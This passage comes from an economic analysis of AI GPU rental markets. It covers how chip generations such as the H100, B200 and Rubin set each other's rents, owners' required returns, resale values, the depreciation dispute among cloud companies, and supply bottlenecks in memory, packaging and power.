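The GB200 rack's advantage depends on the response speed customers want. At 60 tokens a second per user, a GB200 produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary eight-GPU machine. At 130, the advantage almost disappeared, because so few users shared the machine that the work fitted on eight chips. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* reports that in July 2026, a token from another model cost 175% more on the GB200 than on the B200 at 200 tokens a second.

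Speed ratios also change after a chip goes on sale. Patel and colleagues found that better software had doubled B200 throughput at some response speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. One set of H200 results had not improved in four months, because programmers had already brought that chip close to its limit. If software raises the B200's speed from two to three times the H100's, the H100's parity rent falls by a third even if the B200's rent stays the same. An old chip can therefore keep losing value for a year or more after its successor arrives.

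New chips are sometimes little faster than old ones for work other than language models. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, tested scientific programs at the University of Chicago. The B200 was about twice as fast as the H200 at simulating molecules with one program, but no faster on the main step of a quantum-physics calculation. It was 1.4 to 4.4 times as fast as the A100. According to *Terabyte-Scale Analytics in the Blink of an Eye* (2025), an H100 machine on Microsoft's cloud cost three times as much as an A100 machine in March 2025, but the A100s handled 1.72 times as many database queries per dollar, so the H100s were only about 1.7 times as fast.

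A newer chip can be slower than its predecessor at some jobs. Nvidia cut most of the B300's capacity for high-precision arithmetic, and Zand and colleagues found it 16 times slower than the B200 on the quantum-physics calculation. It was also 2–21% slower at serving two Llama models, but 16–21% faster on a large image-recognition model. The B300 rented for about 14% more than the B200 in late November, according to EconoTimes, so only the image-recognition job justified the premium. The Llama results may not last, because software also affects speed. One cluster of B300s took twice as long to produce the first token as another with identical chips but different software. In SemiAnalysis's July comparison at 200 tokens a second, a token cost 34% less on the B300 than on the B200.

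### Which customers set the rent

Each workload has its own parity rent, but the market has roughly one price for an H100. That price depends on which customers providers must attract to rent out all their H100s.

Suppose there are 100 H100s and plenty of B200s renting at $7.21. Customers who train models would pay up to $3.61 for an H100 and want 60 of them. Customers who serve Qwen3-Coder would pay up to $2.61 and want 80. Providers need some of the Qwen3-Coder customers to fill all 100 chips, so the rent cannot stay above $2.61. If newly funded labs raise training demand to 120 chips, the training customers outbid each other until the rent reaches $3.61, a rise of 38%, even though neither chip's speed nor the B200's rent has changed.

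The H100's rent could not rise above parity with the B200 as long as B200s were available at $7.21. Once B200s sell out, this limit disappears, because a customer who cannot get one has to choose between an H100 and doing without, and may pay far more than parity.

### The rent an owner requires

A company considering whether to buy a GPU needs a rent that covers interest on the money tied up in it, the expected loss of value, and running costs such as electricity and maintenance:

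required rent = (interest + expected loss of value + running costs) ÷ hours rented.

For example, suppose a B200 costs $50,000 to buy and $5,000 a year to run, and the owner rents it out 90% of the time. The owner expects the chip to lose 30% of its value in the first year and needs a return of 10% a year. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the neocloud Lambda borrowed at 6.78% in October 2026, but owners require a higher return than lenders do. The second column shows the same calculation if the owner expects a much better chip to arrive within the year and cut the B200's value by half.

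| Cost in the first year | No new generation expected | New generation expected |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Loss of value | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Running costs | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| Required rent per hour | $3.17 | $4.44 |

The expected arrival of a new generation raises the rent a B200 owner needs by 40%, to $4.44, before any of the new chips are installed. Owners can't charge that much just because they need to, but buyers who don't expect to earn it will order fewer B200s or wait for the next chip. This slows the growth of the installed stock and supports rents until the new generation arrives. Rents then fall if enough of the new chips arrive.

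SemiAnalysis's *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, May 2026) estimated that a neocloud would need to charge $4.92 an hour for a Rubin on a five-year contract to earn 15.6% a year, the return on a typical GB300 project. It also applied the parity rule to training. A GB300 cost about $0.70 an hour per petaflop, a unit of arithmetic speed, and at that rate a customer would pay up to $12.25 an hour for a Rubin.

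The gap between $4.92 and $12.25 is the benefit that Nvidia, the neocloud and the customer can split. If enough Rubins arrived that competition among neoclouds pushed the rent of a Rubin down to $4.92, training compute would cost $0.28 per petaflop, and the GB300's rent would have to fall by 60% to match. If Rubins were scarce, their rent could stay close to $12.25, and the GB300's rent would not have to fall. How far a new generation lowers the rent of older chips therefore depends on its volume as well as its speed.

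Owners must also decide how much of the risk to keep. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt, while five-year contracts at several companies brought in $9.7–18.7 million. Building the capacity cost $8.6–11.4 million a year when spread over five years. Part of the extra income from short contracts reflects the shortage at the time, and the rest compensates owners for the risk of needing to find a new customer after a better chip has arrived.

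### When an owner retires a chip

Once a company has bought a GPU, renting it out makes sense as long as the rent exceeds the costs the company would avoid by switching it off. The purchase price no longer affects that decision because the money has already been spent.

These costs can be very low. *Beyond Benchmarks* (WiNGPT Team, 2025) estimated the hourly cost of an A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. The purchase price of about $17,000, spread over three years, came to 64 cents an hour, electricity to 8 cents and maintenance to 6 cents. On these figures, an owner would do better to rent the chip out than to switch it off at any rent above 14 cents an hour. The estimate leaves out the rest of the server, the premises and staff, so the real threshold is higher, but still far below the rent that would justify buying the chip.

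Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, found that the loan agreements of the neoclouds CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. When a rental contract ends, the neocloud offers the same machines to another customer, or to the same one at a new price.

The owner should also retire a working chip if a new one using the same power and space would earn more, after subtracting its purchase price. An owner with spare power in the data centre never has to do this, because they can install the new chips beside the old ones.

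Cloud companies have kept GPUs for a long time. According to Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation*, Microsoft retired machines with three older types of Nvidia GPU seven to nine years after the chips' launch, and those with the V100 after about seven and a half. Hardware failures reduce the stock before then. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, puts the failure rate at about 9% a year, which would leave 57% of the chips after six years if owners repaired none.

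### The test that Blackwell provided

In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) quotes the remark and treats it as somewhat credible. Huang was promoting the new chips, but the parity rule gave some reason to agree with him.

The blog also quotes the journalist Bryce Elder, who reported that the lowest B200 rent had fallen from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 by the autumn. At that rent, an H100 would have had to rent for $1.27 an hour to do the same fine-tuning work at equal cost, and for $1.01 to match the B200 on serving Qwen3-Coder. An H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October. If customers had been free to switch, its rent should have fallen by at least a quarter.

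The H100's rent instead rose to about $2.40 by April 2026. The B200's rent had risen faster, reaching $4.95 on Ornn's index in mid-April. This raised the H100's parity rent to $2.25 for fine-tuning and $1.79 for serving Qwen3-Coder. The forecast of low Hopper rents failed largely because it assumed that Blackwell rents would stay low.

Blackwell reduced the H100's rent relative to its own. The lowest B200 rent in autumn 2025 was about 1.6 times the rent of a one-year H100 contract, and by late November 2026 the B200 rented for 2.3 times as much as the H100 on Silicon Data's indexes. This comparison mixes different kinds of rent, but data from a single source show the same trend. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that, by Silicon Data's figures, the B200's spot rent rose 28% between May and November 2026, much more than the H100's or the A100's. Without Blackwell, H100 rents would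 probably have risen more, since customers would have had fewer chips to share.

H100 rents held up partly because ordinary customers could rent few Blackwell chips. The largest labs took most of the big new clusters but kept their Hoppers, so few older chips were freed for others to rent. New capacity was booked months ahead, so other customers had little chance to choose Blackwell, even though it was the better bargain.

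The H100 also remained well suited to a lot of work, particularly training and smaller models. This matters most for explaining rents in late 2025, when neoclouds still had spare GPUs and were competing on price. That November, a16z's *Charts of the Week* reported that H100 and A100 rents had steadied after falling in the spring and summer, and that CoreWeave's customers were renewing H100 contracts at only 5% below the original value. A general shortage cannot easily explain renewals on those terms.

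The shortage is a better explanation for the rise in 2026, when even GPUs that were poor value for serving large models sold out. H100s also rented for more than parity for both fine-tuning and serving in April, which makes sense if many of their renters could not get a B200. The H100's high rent in a sold-out market is therefore weak evidence of what it will rent for once customers can choose between chips.

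### What used GPUs sell for

A chip's resale price should reflect the rent buyers expect it to earn over its remaining life, minus running costs. Barkr, which sells valuations to lenders, publishes a like-for-like index of second-hand GPU prices. The index rose from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026. H100s sold for $25,000 to $30,000, down from a peak of more than $40,000 in late 2023, and A100s sold for $10,000 to $15,000.

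Resale prices and rents moved in the same direction in the months with good data on both. One-year H100 contracts became more expensive between October 2025 and March 2026, and Barkr's index also rose, by 7.65% in March alone. Barkr concludes that resale prices have separated from rents because H100 rents had fallen by 60–70% from a peak of about $8 in early 2024, but that peak was a shortage price.

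The prices also suggest that buyers did not expect high rents to last. Someone who paid $27,500 for an H100, rented it out constantly at $2.35 an hour and spent 50 cents an hour to run it would recover the purchase price in about 20 months. The buyer also needs a server, networking and a site with power, which lengthens the payback. Even so, a buyer confident of six more years at that rent would have been willing to pay much more.

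Sources disagree about how a GPU loses value as it ages. Barkr finds that it typically loses 30–40% of its list price in the first year and then holds its value for two to four years. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the H100 had kept nearly 80% of its original value after four years. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) fitted a curve to second-hand prices of the V100 and the 40 GB A100:

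P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age, and τ sets how long the decline takes. The fitted β was above 1, so the loss of value speeds up with age. With illustrative values of β = 2 and τ = 5 years, a chip keeps 96% of its value after one year, 70% after three and 37% after five.

The sources measure different chips from different starting prices, and the shortage has held up H100 prices, which might otherwise have fallen. If *DumpsterCluster* is right about how chips lose value over time, a chip that has held its value for three or four years could still lose most of it in the next two.

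Lenders depend on the rent GPUs earn in these later years. Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026) describes a $2.6 billion loan from August 2026 that runs for about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average about three. If CoreWeave still owes money when those contracts end, repayment depends on what the GPUs can earn in the loan's last two years.

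DSHR's Blog described a bad case for a lender, in which the borrower defaults after one year. A six-month wait before the next generation starts shipping could leave the chips worth 20% of their purchase price, while a five-year depreciation schedule still values them at 80%. The H100's resale price stayed far above 20% of its purchase price after Blackwell arrived. But a lender forced to sell tens of thousands of chips at once would get less than the usual price, and American export controls rule out Chinese buyers for the most advanced ones.

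### The depreciation dispute

Companies spread the price of a GPU over the years they expect to use it, and the annual charge against profit is called depreciation. A company that buys $60 billion of GPUs records a cost of $10 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, and $20 billion a year if it expects three. The six-year schedule makes reported profit $10 billion a year higher for the first three years.

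In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of overstating their profits in this way. He put the useful life of their chips at two to three years and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to DSHR's Blog, *The Economist* calculated that a three-year depreciation schedule would reduce the combined market value of five large technology companies by $780 billion, and a two-year schedule by $1.6 trillion. The calculation assumes that investors would keep paying the same multiple of the lower profits.

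The companies lengthened their depreciation schedules just as Nvidia was speeding up its releases. Microsoft moved from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Amazon and Oracle went from five to six in 2024, and Meta from five to five and a half in January 2025. Amazon then returned to five years for some of its equipment, citing faster technology development, and expected this to cut its 2025 operating profit by $700 million. DSHR's Blog (2026) expresses doubt that chips more than two generations old can earn enough to cover their power, cooling and space.

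Blockworks' *Friday charts* reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said A100s shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization". Some A100 contracts now run to 2029, when the chip will be nine years old. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes a neocloud executive whose company still uses GPUs it has fully written off.

Full utilisation shows only that A100s earn more than they cost to run, which could be true at a rent of 30 cents an hour. To justify a six-year depreciation schedule, a chip must also earn enough to cover its annual depreciation. For an H100 that cost $50,000 to buy and install, depreciation is 95 cents an hour over six years, or $1.90 over three. With running costs of 50 cents an hour, the owner needs a rent of $1.45 on the six-year schedule or $2.40 on the three-year one, before interest. The one-year rent stayed above $1.45 even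 at its low of $1.70, and in April 2026 it was just high enough to cover the $2.40.

Blockworks also cites the analyst Azeem Azhar's figures for the whole industry outside China. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue from AI computing was $25 billion and depreciation was $21 billion, not counting financing costs. If the companies had used depreciation schedules half as long, depreciation would have been about $42 billion and the industry would have made a large loss. Revenue therefore covered depreciation on the schedules the companies had chosen, but Azhar's figures do not show whether those schedules were right.

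The dispute is about how quickly rents will fall. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) defines economic depreciation as the decline in what an asset can earn, which increases when better alternatives appear and is reduced by market growth. The paper is about AI models, but the same reasoning applies to chips. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) estimates that the purchase price of a given amount of GPU computing falls by about 30% a year, or 41% when measured at the lowest numerical precision each chip supports.

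If a chip's rent fell at the same 30% a year, its owner would collect 74% of six years' rent in the first three years, or 83% if it fell at 41% a year. A six-year straight-line depreciation schedule records only half the chip's cost in those three years, so early profits would look too high and later ones too low, even if the chip ran for the full six years. If growing demand kept the rent constant, half the rent would arrive in the first three years, matching the schedule.

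H100 rents have so far stayed closer to the second case. The one-year contract rent fell by only about 8% a year between early 2023 and April 2026. Chips bought in 2023 still had considerable value after three years, so a life of two to three years was too short for them. However, most of Burry's $176 billion concerns chips that companies bought later, in larger numbers, when Nvidia was planning a new generation every year.

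For those chips, the best test is what customers pay on new contracts once they can easily get a newer generation. Burry's estimate would be wrong if four- and five-year-old GPUs then still rented for enough to cover their running costs and depreciation on a six-year schedule, or about $1.45 an hour for the H100. The six-year assumption would be in doubt if prices on new H100 contracts fell well below that in 2027 or 2028, or if other cloud companies followed Amazon in shortening their schedules. Rents on contracts signed during the shortage can't show whether the assumption is right, however long those contracts run.

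## What limits the date and volume of a new generation

A new chip generation cannot lower rental prices for older chips until customers can rent it in quantity. That usually happens more than a year after the announcement, because each GPU passes through several factories and then needs a data center with enough power. A shortage at any of these steps reduces the number of GPUs that reach the market.

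### From finished design to rentable GPU

Once Nvidia finishes a design, TSMC makes a few samples for Nvidia's engineers to test. If they find a fault, TSMC may have to change the masks it uses to print the circuits and start new wafers, which can add several months. Nvidia had its first Rubin samples in the laboratory in autumn 2025. Jensen Huang expected mass production within about a year, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*.

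In volume production, TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers while the memory makers produce stacks of HBM. TSMC then mounts the processor dies (the pieces cut from the wafer) and the memory stacks side by side on a layer of very fine wiring, an advanced packaging process it calls CoWoS. The assembly sits on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the rest of the machine. Companies such as Foxconn then build and test racks containing these packages, and the cloud company installs the racks in its data centre.

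The table gives rough industry norms, assuming that the factories have room for the order.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Wafers at TSMC | 3–5 months |
| HBM, made at the same time | 5–7 months |
| Advanced packaging and testing | 1–2 months |
| Rack assembly and testing | 1–2 months |
| Installation in a building that is ready | 1–2 months |
| A new building with power and cooling | 1–3 years, or longer with a new grid connection |

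Memory takes longest to make, so a GPU needs about 8 to 13 months from the start of production to its first paying customer. Rubin's timeline fits this range. *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026) reports that Rubin entered production in January 2026, began shipping in volume in August, and was available, though scarce, from several cloud providers by mid-November.

Supply therefore responds slowly to rental prices. If a cloud company saw its GPUs sell out in February 2026 and ordered more that month, it could expect to start renting out the new ones between October 2026 and March 2027. The wait would be much longer if suppliers first had to build new factories.

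### The scarcest input

Every working GPU needs all of these inputs, so the scarcest one sets the total:

GPUs = the smallest of (supply of each input ÷ amount needed per GPU).

Suppose that the supply of each input in one quarter is enough for the following number of GPUs.

| Input | GPUs it allows |
|---|---|
| Wafers | 600,000 |
| Advanced packaging | 550,000 |
| Rack assembly | 500,000 |
| Powered sites | 450,000 |
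| HBM | 400,000 |

Customers get 400,000 GPUs because there is only enough HBM for that many, so more packaging capacity would add none. If the memory makers delivered 25% more HBM, there would be enough for 500,000 GPUs, but output would rise by only 12.5% because the powered sites could hold only 450,000.

When HBM is the scarcest input, the number of GPUs that can be built depends on how much memory the designer gives each one. If the HBM supply is fixed, doubling the memory per GPU halves the number of GPUs. The next table assumes that memory makers can deliver 1.44 billion gigabytes of HBM a year.

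| Memory per GPU | GPUs per year |
|---|---|
| 192 GB | 7.5 million |
| 256 GB | 5.6 million |
| 288 GB, as in Rubin | 5 million |
| 576 GB | 2.5 million |
| 1,000 GB | 1.44 million |

The total amount of memory is the same in every row. Putting less memory on each GPU therefore allows more GPUs to be built, which adds arithmetic capacity for training and reading prompts but no room for the KV caches of waiting agents. Total memory bandwidth also stays the same if the stacks are of the same kind. The number of GPUs can rise fivefold without increasing the number of agents they can keep in memory.

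### Why memory is short

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large quantities, and they also make most of the ordinary memory in phones, computers and servers. Micron has estimated that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DDR5 memory. Each extra gigabyte of HBM therefore displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary memory, unless the company builds another factory, which takes two years or more.

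AI servers also add to demand for ordinary memory. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs contains 20.7 terabytes of HBM and, according to Nvidia's product page, up to 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X for its CPUs. If memory makers move wafers from LPDDR5X to HBM to relieve the HBM shortage, they make another part of the same rack scarcer.

The brokerage Bernstein warned that the price of HBM4, the memory used in Rubin, would triple to $53 per gigabyte and that a Rubin rack would reach $9.1 million, according to a headline on Wccftech. At that price, the HBM for one Rubin costs about $15,300, up from about $5,100, and the HBM for a rack costs $1.1 million, still only about 12% of the rack's price. Buyers who expect high rents will pay it, so more expensive memory alone does not stop many orders, but it raises the rent that a new cluster has to earn.

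Memory makers also have to meet Nvidia's speed and reliability requirements. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPUs enter production* reported in 2025 that Nvidia had received HBM4 samples from all the major makers. These samples were weak evidence of how much memory Nvidia would get in 2026, because a company can produce a few good samples long before it can produce millions of stacks that pass the tests.

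### Wafers, packaging and substrates

Each Rubin GPU contains two dies, each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 such dies, enough for 30 GPUs. A million Rubins would take about 33,000 wafers if every die worked, and about 48,000 if 70% did. TSMC makes the GPU dies on its 3-nanometre production lines, where Nvidia competes for capacity with companies that design phone, computer and other AI chips. TweakTown reported that TSMC was increasing its 3-nanometre output by 50%, partly at Nvidia's request. That increase covers all of TSMC's customers, and TweakTown did not report Nvidia's share.

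The packaging capacity a generation needs depends on the area of each package as well as the number of GPUs. Nvidia originally designed Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, with four dies and 16 memory stacks, twice as many of each as Rubin. A packaging line would probably finish at most half as many Rubin Ultra packages as Rubin packages in a month.

In November 2026, Nvidia announced that Amkor and SPIL, two packaging companies, would add capacity for its current and future chips. It also signed an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, which plans to raise the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Kinsus expects to start production with the new capacity in the second half of 2027 and to reach the full increase in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the announcement. Very little of this added capacity can help Rubin, and it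 will mostly serve Feynman, the generation Nvidia plans for 2028.

Nvidia secures capacity from its suppliers by promising to buy their output. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The purchase promises give suppliers the confidence to expand, but they also make Nvidia's output less responsive to GPU rental prices. If demand weakened in 2027, Nvidia would already have agreed to pay for many of the parts, so it would have a strong reason to keep selling GPUs, even at lower prices.

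### Power and buildings

A hundred megawatts can power about 48,000 GB300s, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, or 40,000 Rubins, according to Nvidia. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per GB300 and 2.5 per Rubin, including cooling and everything else on the site, so a million Rubins need 2.5 gigawatts. Nvidia's figure assumes that the operator uses Nvidia's power-management software, and a site without it would support fewer Rubins.

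ServeTheHome (2026) reports from the Hot Chips conference that a 100-megawatt Rubin site contains 11 petabytes (11 million gigabytes) of HBM4. At that ratio, if the memory makers deliver 110 petabytes, Nvidia can fill one gigawatt of sites with Rubins. If only 800 megawatts are ready, power is the limit and a fifth of the GPUs can't be installed yet. If 1.2 gigawatts are ready, memory is the limit and a sixth of the power goes unused.

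Building a data centre can take a year, but getting a grid connection, transformers and backup generators often takes longer. Some companies avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own electricity. In 2024, xAI fitted out a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days and ran part of it on gas turbines. Few sites have both a suitable building and a gas supply, though, and turbine makers also have long backlogs.

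New GPUs need suitable buildings as well as enough power. Nvidia cools its racks of 72 GPUs with liquid, but many older data centres can cool machines only with air, so a building with spare electricity may still be unable to take a Rubin rack. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's partners now offer complete Rubin data centres in containers, assembled and tested before delivery. These shorten construction on site, but the site still needs a grid connection. The same announcement includes a plan for up to two gigawatts of data centres in Australia by 2027, enough for about 800,000 Rubins if the developers finish all of it.

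### Announcement, shipment and rental

Reports that a new GPU has "arrived" can refer to any of four events. At the announcement, the company presents a design. At first shipment, a few customers get machines to test. Volume shipment begins when the factories deliver thousands of racks. Rentable capacity exists when an ordinary customer can rent the GPU from a cloud company, and the GPU can't compete with older chips for that customer until then.

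Blackwell's rollout shows how long a new generation can take to reach the rental market. Nvidia announced the chips in March 2024. In August it told investors that it had changed a mask because too few of the chips were usable. It sold $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and CoreWeave began general rental of GB200 racks in February, 11 months after the announcement. By May 2025, Nvidia said that the largest cloud companies were each installing nearly 1,000 racks a week. The cloud companies used most of these GPUs themselves or rented them to large customers on long contracts. B200s reached the rental market in large numbers only in November 2025, 20 months after the announcement.

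These dates help explain why Blackwell's early sales had little effect on H100 rental prices, although the dates cover two different products, the B200 and the GB200 rack.

### Rubin's course to volume shipment

Nvidia announced Rubin in June 2024. In 2025 it planned to start volume production in the second half of 2026, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab*. Nvidia then declared "full production" long before customers could use the chip. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* reported that customers would get their first chips later in the year. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reported a second declaration. In practice, "full production" meant that factories had begun making the parts.

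By June 2026, doubts about Vera Rubin's schedule had spread, but server suppliers rejected them and expected deliveries to pick up from the third quarter (Lee, 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*). In mid-July, Nvidia's Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin machines, and the company said its roadmap was intact (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). The first systems were powering on by 21 July (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift*).

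The denial proved correct about the date. Nvidia began volume shipments in its third fiscal quarter, which ran from late July to 25 October, within the period it had named a year earlier. Peterson dates them to August. TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), a Brazilian report from 29 October, says that shipments to customers began only the week before. Volume shipments must have started earlier, because Nvidia had already earned billions of dollars from Rubin by then. It is unknown whether Nvidia delivered as many Rubins as it had originally planned, since it does not publish the number.

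### The October revision

Rubin arrived with slower memory than Nvidia had advertised. In 2025, Nvidia raised its original bandwidth target to 20.5 terabytes a second, SemiAnalysis reported. In January 2026, it raised the target again, to 22.2, to stay ahead of a competing AMD chip, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%*. In October, Nvidia lowered the published figure. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, called the change a quiet edit to the specification sheet.

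The table combines figures from TecStudio and from a Hungarian report, PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. NVLink connects the GPUs in a machine.

| Specification | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth of one Rubin | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −13% |
| NVLink speed of one Rubin | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s | −17% |
| Memory bandwidth of a 72-GPU rack | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | −11% |
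| Network bandwidth of a 72-GPU rack | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | +13% |
| Memory bandwidth of an eight-GPU machine | 176 TB/s | 130 TB/s | −26% |
| Memory of an eight-GPU machine | 2.3 TB | 2 TB | −13% |

The eight-GPU machine, which smaller customers are more likely to rent, lost the most. Each of its GPUs now has about 250 GB of memory and 16 terabytes a second of bandwidth, still twice the B200's.

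Nvidia confirmed the new figures. It told the website Wccftech that the old figures were preliminary targets and that the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production. It also said that outside benchmarks had used machines with the final specifications, so their results remain valid. Nvidia's explanation is consistent with SemiAnalysis's report of problems at the memory makers but does not confirm it.

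A lower memory speed can also increase the number of GPUs Nvidia can make. By SemiAnalysis's figures, 20.5 terabytes a second requires each memory connection to carry 10 gigabits a second, so 22 terabytes requires about 10.7 gigabits, and 19.2 about 9.4. Suppose that 60% of the HBM4 stacks work reliably at 10.7 gigabits a second and 80% at 9.4. The lower target then gives Nvidia a third more usable stacks and, if memory is the scarcest input, a third more GPUs. Each GPU has 13% less bandwidth, but their total bandwidth is 16% higher. The 60% and 80% are invented, and Nvidia has not given volume as its reason. Still, the lower specification may bring down rents sooner than the faster chip would have.

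### How many Rubins have arrived

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centre products. Rubin accounted for $20 billion, according to Shilov, or about 19% of the data centre total. Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, according to TechPowerUp, and Google and Oracle had made theirs generally available to customers.

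Nvidia called this the fastest product ramp in its history, as it had said of Blackwell's. Rubin's $20 billion is well above the $11 billion from Blackwell's first large quarter, but a Rubin rack costs much more. At Bernstein's figure of $9.1 million per rack, $20 billion buys about 2,200 racks, or 158,000 GPUs. The actual number is probably higher, because Nvidia receives only part of the price of a finished rack and the first buyers may have paid less. Even at half that price, $20 billion would buy about 316,000 GPUs, less than a tenth of the 3.4 million Blackwells that Nvidia had sold in racks by the end of 2025. Rubin was therefore too scarce in November to have much direct effect on rental prices for older chips.

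Nvidia's latest forecasts suggest more volume. The company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, and *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its revenue growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to roughly 75%. Some of that growth may come from higher prices, though, because Shilov reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for that year. If its average price per GPU rose by 20%, revenue growth of 75% would mean only about 46% more GPUs.

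### Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack

Nvidia plans to follow Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027. At its spring 2026 conference, it displayed the chip with four processor dies and one terabyte of HBM4E, a faster successor to HBM4. It also designed a new rack, called Kyber, that holds 144 Rubin Ultra chips.

Rubin Ultra may have considerably less memory than planned. In August 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia was testing versions with 192 or 256 GB, some with fewer than 16 memory stacks and some with HBM4 instead of HBM4E. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* notes that SemiAnalysis had reported something similar earlier. Nvidia has not confirmed the tests and may never sell these versions. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, treats the tests as a sign that the worsening HBM shortage has begun to change even Nvidia's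 most advanced products.

With a fixed memory supply, Nvidia could make about five times as many Rubin Ultras with 192 GB as with one terabyte, but customers would need more of them for each model. Kimi K2.6's 500 GB of weights fit on one GPU with a terabyte of memory and leave half of it free for users' KV caches. With 192 GB per GPU, the weights need three GPUs and leave only 76 GB free across all three. A cloud company would have to buy more GPUs to serve the same agents, so renting the 192 GB version might not be cheaper overall, even at a lower price per GPU-hour.

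SemiAnalysis reported in summer 2026 that Nvidia's Kyber rack had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware "Our roadmap is intact", which neither confirms nor denies the delay, and Shilov pointed out that Huang's promises in July did not address it. In November, Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, kept Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Those dates don't rule out a delay to Kyber, since Nvidia could sell Rubin Ultra in 2027 in a rack like the present one and release Kyber a year later.

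A delay to Kyber would most affect customers who run very large models or need fast responses, because its main advantage is that many more GPUs can work together at full speed. Data centres also need preparation for Kyber, since Nvidia has described racks that draw about 600 kilowatts, more than three times the 180 kilowatts that a Rubin rack draws at 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. A delay would give operators another year to build suitable rooms, and would keep the racks they already know how to install in production for longer.

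### Are chips or powered sites scarcer?

If data centers with power have empty space, every additional GPU adds to the installed stock. In the earlier model of rents, 5% more GPUs lower the rent by 6% if the elasticity is 0.8 and by 11% if it is 0.4. If every site is full, the additional GPUs stay in storage and rents do not change, unless owners remove older machines to make room.

The scarcest input seems to have shifted since 2025 from data centre space to chips and then to financing, according to Nishball and colleagues. In November 2025, an analyst asked Huang which of power, financing, memory or chip manufacturing was the biggest bottleneck. He said all four were constraints but that Nvidia could solve them by planning ahead, according to a summary by VectorShift, a software company.

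Most of the evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests that the main limit was the supply of chips, especially their memory. In August, Nvidia forecast 70% growth for the next year and said that demand was higher still. AsiaAI.FYI's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin* (2026), which summarises a Korean report, concludes that supply was holding the company back. Nvidia benefits from the impression that demand exceeds supply, so its word alone would not be enough to show this. But it also signed contracts for more packaging and substrates, which would make little sense if it expected its customers to have nowhere to install the GPUs.

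The price of HBM4 is stronger evidence that powered sites are not the only limit. If they were, Nvidia would have no use for additional memory and little reason to pay three times as much for it. Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of its products, to fall from 74.9% to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, which is consistent with suppliers having gained bargaining power. The price is not conclusive, because ordinary memory had also become much more profitable, so memory makers would have demanded more for HBM anyway.

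Kerravala reports that the hyperscalers also brought their first Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time the equivalent Blackwell racks had taken, so these GPUs did not wait for power. However, the hyperscalers already had experience with similar racks from Blackwell, and companies send their first racks to their best-prepared sites. Later sites may take much longer.

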